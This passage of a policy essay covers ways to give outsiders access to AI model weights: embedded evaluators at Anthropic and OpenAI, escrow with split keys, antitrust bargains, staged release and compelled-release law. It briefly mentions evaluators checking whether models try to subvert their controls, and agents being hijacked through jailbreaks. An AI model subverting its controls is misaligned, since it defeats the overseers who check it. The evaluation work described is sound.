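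Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the missing text. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

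Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about a model's safety would help malicious people or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. For a government that wants to hold developers to account, this arrangement provides much of what publishing the weights would, and some things it wouldn't, such as records of how the model behaved in training.

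OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
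- Goodfire will study models' internal calculations during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the evaluators can access: source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment where the evaluators can work with the weights without removing them from the building.

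But the evaluators still have less access than an employee would. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

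Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something. thezvi, who describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

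The length of a visit also matters. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Four months should allow more careful work.

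Both companies still choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. A legal duty to provide access would remove that weakness. The European Commission's rules already let it request any access that a developer gives its own employees. Such a duty would carry much less legal risk than publication, as long as the evaluators had to keep trade secrets confidential.

### Escrow

Unlike inspection, escrow might help a customer whose supplier disappears. In escrow, a neutral third party holds something valuable and hands it over only if a stated event occurs. Companies have used escrow for ordinary software for decades. For example, a bank that depends on a small supplier's program can ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The same kind of contract could cover model weights.

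If weights are released when their developer becomes insolvent, the trigger is easy to prove, because there will be a court filing. But the weights might be the most valuable thing the developer has left, and publishing them would leave its creditors with much less to sell. It would be fairer to release them only to existing customers, who would have to keep them secret.

US bankruptcy law partly supports placing model weights in escrow. Since 1988 it has let a company with a licence to a bankrupt firm's trade secrets keep its rights under the licence and under related agreements, which can include escrow. But a customer of an online AI service normally has no licence to the weights, so the contract would have to grant one in advance.

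Foreign governments may worry more about an order like the one the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026. An escrow contract could also make such an order a trigger for releasing the weights, but a custodian in the United States would probably have to obey the same order. Sending the weights to a custodian in Europe beforehand would avoid this problem only if the US government allowed the export.

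The custodian shouldn't be able to use the model. It can store an encrypted file while other people hold the key, and a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets them divide the key so that none of them has it alone. Suppose that the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

It gives one point on the line to each of three people: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can recover the key. The line rises by 13 − 10 = 3 with each step, so the key, which is the line's height at x = 0, is 10 − 3 = 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic, and they use a curve instead of a line when more than two people must agree. The organisation that manages the internet's domain name system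 protects a backup of its master key in a similar way, so that any five of seven people can restore it.

Dividing the key makes theft much harder. Suppose that five people hold shares, that any three can rebuild the key, and that each has a 2% chance a year of having a share stolen, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least three is:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%

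With a single keyholder it would be 2%. The thief would also need the encrypted file. But splitting the key means the deposit becomes useless if three of the five keyholders lose their shares.

The custodian would also have to guard its copy about as well as the developer does, accept a new deposit with every new model, and check that each deposit works. The deposit would have to include the tokenizer and the software as well as the weights, and customers would need chips ready on the day the custodian released it. Few customers could afford to keep chips idle until then, so escrow would suit a large bank or a ministry better than a clinic.

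In November 2025, Anthropic made a simpler arrangement than escrow, promising to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But the promise may end if Anthropic shuts down, which is when a customer would need an escrow agent.

### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain under which some weights do become public. It has four steps:

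1. Congress protects AI labs from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models.
2. A lab that wants the protection commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators test each version for risk.
4. The lab publishes the versions that pass.

The schedule matters because American companies now release open weights irregularly, so businesses can't plan around them and often build on Chinese models, which the institute considers less secure. It cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking tricks, compared with 8% for American models. Software agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. The hijacking result is the better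 argument for the proposal, because criminals can strip the refusals out of any open-weight model, but an honest business benefits if its agent resists attack.

Some antitrust officials doubt that the labs need protection from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. In 2014, the two agencies issued a policy statement that gave companies some reassurance about sharing technical information on cyberattacks.

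An August article in Just Security argues that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other labs. The lawyers have more reason to worry about agreements to slow AI development, which a court could treat as competitors agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight finds that existing statutes only partly protect such agreements.

This disagreement affects how much the labs would gain from the bargain. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. If that guidance reassured the labs about sharing information on threats, they would already have most of what the Manhattan Institute is offering and little reason to publish anything in exchange. An exemption for slowing development would be a bigger reward, but it would also do more harm to competition if the labs abused it.

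The institute acknowledges that a released model must be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to companies' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. A model that beats every existing open-weight model necessarily gives people new capabilities, possibly including new ways to cause harm. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass a model on time, so the agreement would need to let a lab miss a date without losing its protection.

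A lab that released its weights in exchange for antitrust protection could not take them back if Congress later repealed the protection. A cautious lab would therefore want the protection guaranteed for several years after each release.

The bargain is legally much safer than an order. In Horne, the Supreme Court ruled that selling raisins was not a special benefit the government could withhold from growers. An antitrust exemption plainly is such a benefit, so a lab that accepted one would struggle to argue later that the government had taken its weights.

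### Releasing a model in stages

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe it has proved to be. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded the thresholds but was useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, through an application process like UK Biobank's for medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't reveal the weights.

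The sandbox is a better option than restricted downloads. The LLaMA leak shows how easily weights shared through a restricted download can become public, so such downloads should be a last resort for a dangerous model.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, describes a similar path for its own models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A limited group first uses the model online. Access then widens to the public under monitoring, and the company may eventually release the weights. Before any release, customers can fine-tune the model on the company's machines, which gives them most of the benefits of having the weights while the company can still watch for misuse and cut people off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage, but the argument is sound.

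The company applied its method to two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, to see what people could do without the safeguards. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that when the full Inkling weights came out in July, the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing.

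But neither model was at the frontier, so the comparison with existing open-weight models was favourable. A model well ahead of the others couldn't pass the same test so easily. Thinking Machines admits it hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop a release.

Some developers have released weights after a delay. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse before releasing each larger one. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. But most leading American labs keep even their old models closed, which the Manhattan Institute attributes partly to fear of distillation.

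A rule can delay publication until a set date or until a particular event. Requiring publication of every model after two years would be simple, but the requirement would apply even if nothing comparable had become public. A safer rule would require publication only after independent tests showed that an equally capable open-weight model was available. By then the release would add little danger and make little difference to the developer or its customers, but researchers could examine a model that millions of people had used.

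*Position (2025)*, a paper on small "analog" models, proposes requiring frontier labs to release a model built like their main one but a small fraction of the size, after a delay that allows for security concerns. Researchers could study the small model and apply what they learned to the large one, and the paper cites evidence that such findings transfer reliably. The developer would not have to publish the large model's weights, its most valuable file. But a small model might lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous, so regulators would still have to inspect the original. The developer could also object that the small model reveals design secrets.

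### Publicly funded open models

A government that pays for a model can publish it without taking a private developer's property. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus on a public supercomputer and released it in September 2025 with its code and the means to reconstruct its training data. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build open models for science.

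These projects are much smaller than the leading companies'. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per weight per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A public model at this scale can't replace a frontier model, but it can serve schools and researchers. It also gives them training data and code, which an order to publish a company's weights would not.

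Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Representative Gabe Evans sponsored and which advanced in September. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) summarises the bill's aim as promoting American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in Chinese state media, calls this a double standard. As both articles describe it, the bill could increase demand for open models, but it wouldn't by itself produce a better one.

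Publishing a publicly funded model carries the same safety risk as any other release, but the government can have dangerous material filtered out of the training data from the start.

### What would a law on compelled release have to decide?

A legislature that still wanted to compel publication would first have to choose who makes the decision. In the United States, the Clean Air Act divides a similar decision among three parties. A court can order a patent owner to license technology that others need to meet certain pollution limits, but only if the Environmental Protection Agency asks for the order and the attorney general finds that no reasonable alternative exists and that competition could suffer. The judge must also hold a hearing and set reasonable terms. Compelled publication of weights should require at least as many checks because, unlike a patent licence, it can't be reversed.

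The law would also have to fit with any power to block releases, like the one in the Senate's September draft (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If one agency could order a release that another could forbid, the developer might face contradictory orders. The agency responsible for safety should therefore be able to veto release orders.

Before publishing a model's weights, the government would need test results for the exact file it meant to publish. The testers should fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compare it both with today's open-weight models and with a fixed earlier baseline. The law should specify what happens if the results are unclear. The sensible default is to keep the weights secret, because publication can't be undone and the government can still publish them later.

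The developer should get notice, the test results and a chance to answer them before an independent judge. Parts of the hearing would have to be closed to the public, since the evidence might include instructions for an attack. The law should specify how to calculate compensation and who pays it, so that the government knows the likely cost before it decides. It should also specify who is liable if someone misuses the model. A developer that published under protest could fairly ask for immunity, but victims might then have nobody to sue unless the government accepted responsibility.

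Appeals are the hardest part to design. Because a court cannot undo publication as it can most government decisions, the developer would need an automatic right to keep the weights secret until the last appeal had failed. If testing took two months, the hearing four and the appeals twelve, the weights would come out 18 months after the process began. If open-weight models take four to seven months to match the best closed ones, the published model would by then be roughly a year behind models that anyone could already download.

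A legislature could save time by passing a general rule for models that developers haven't yet trained. Companies could challenge the rule once, before it applied to anyone, and each model would then need only the safety tests. But a standing rule would discourage investment more than a single order would.
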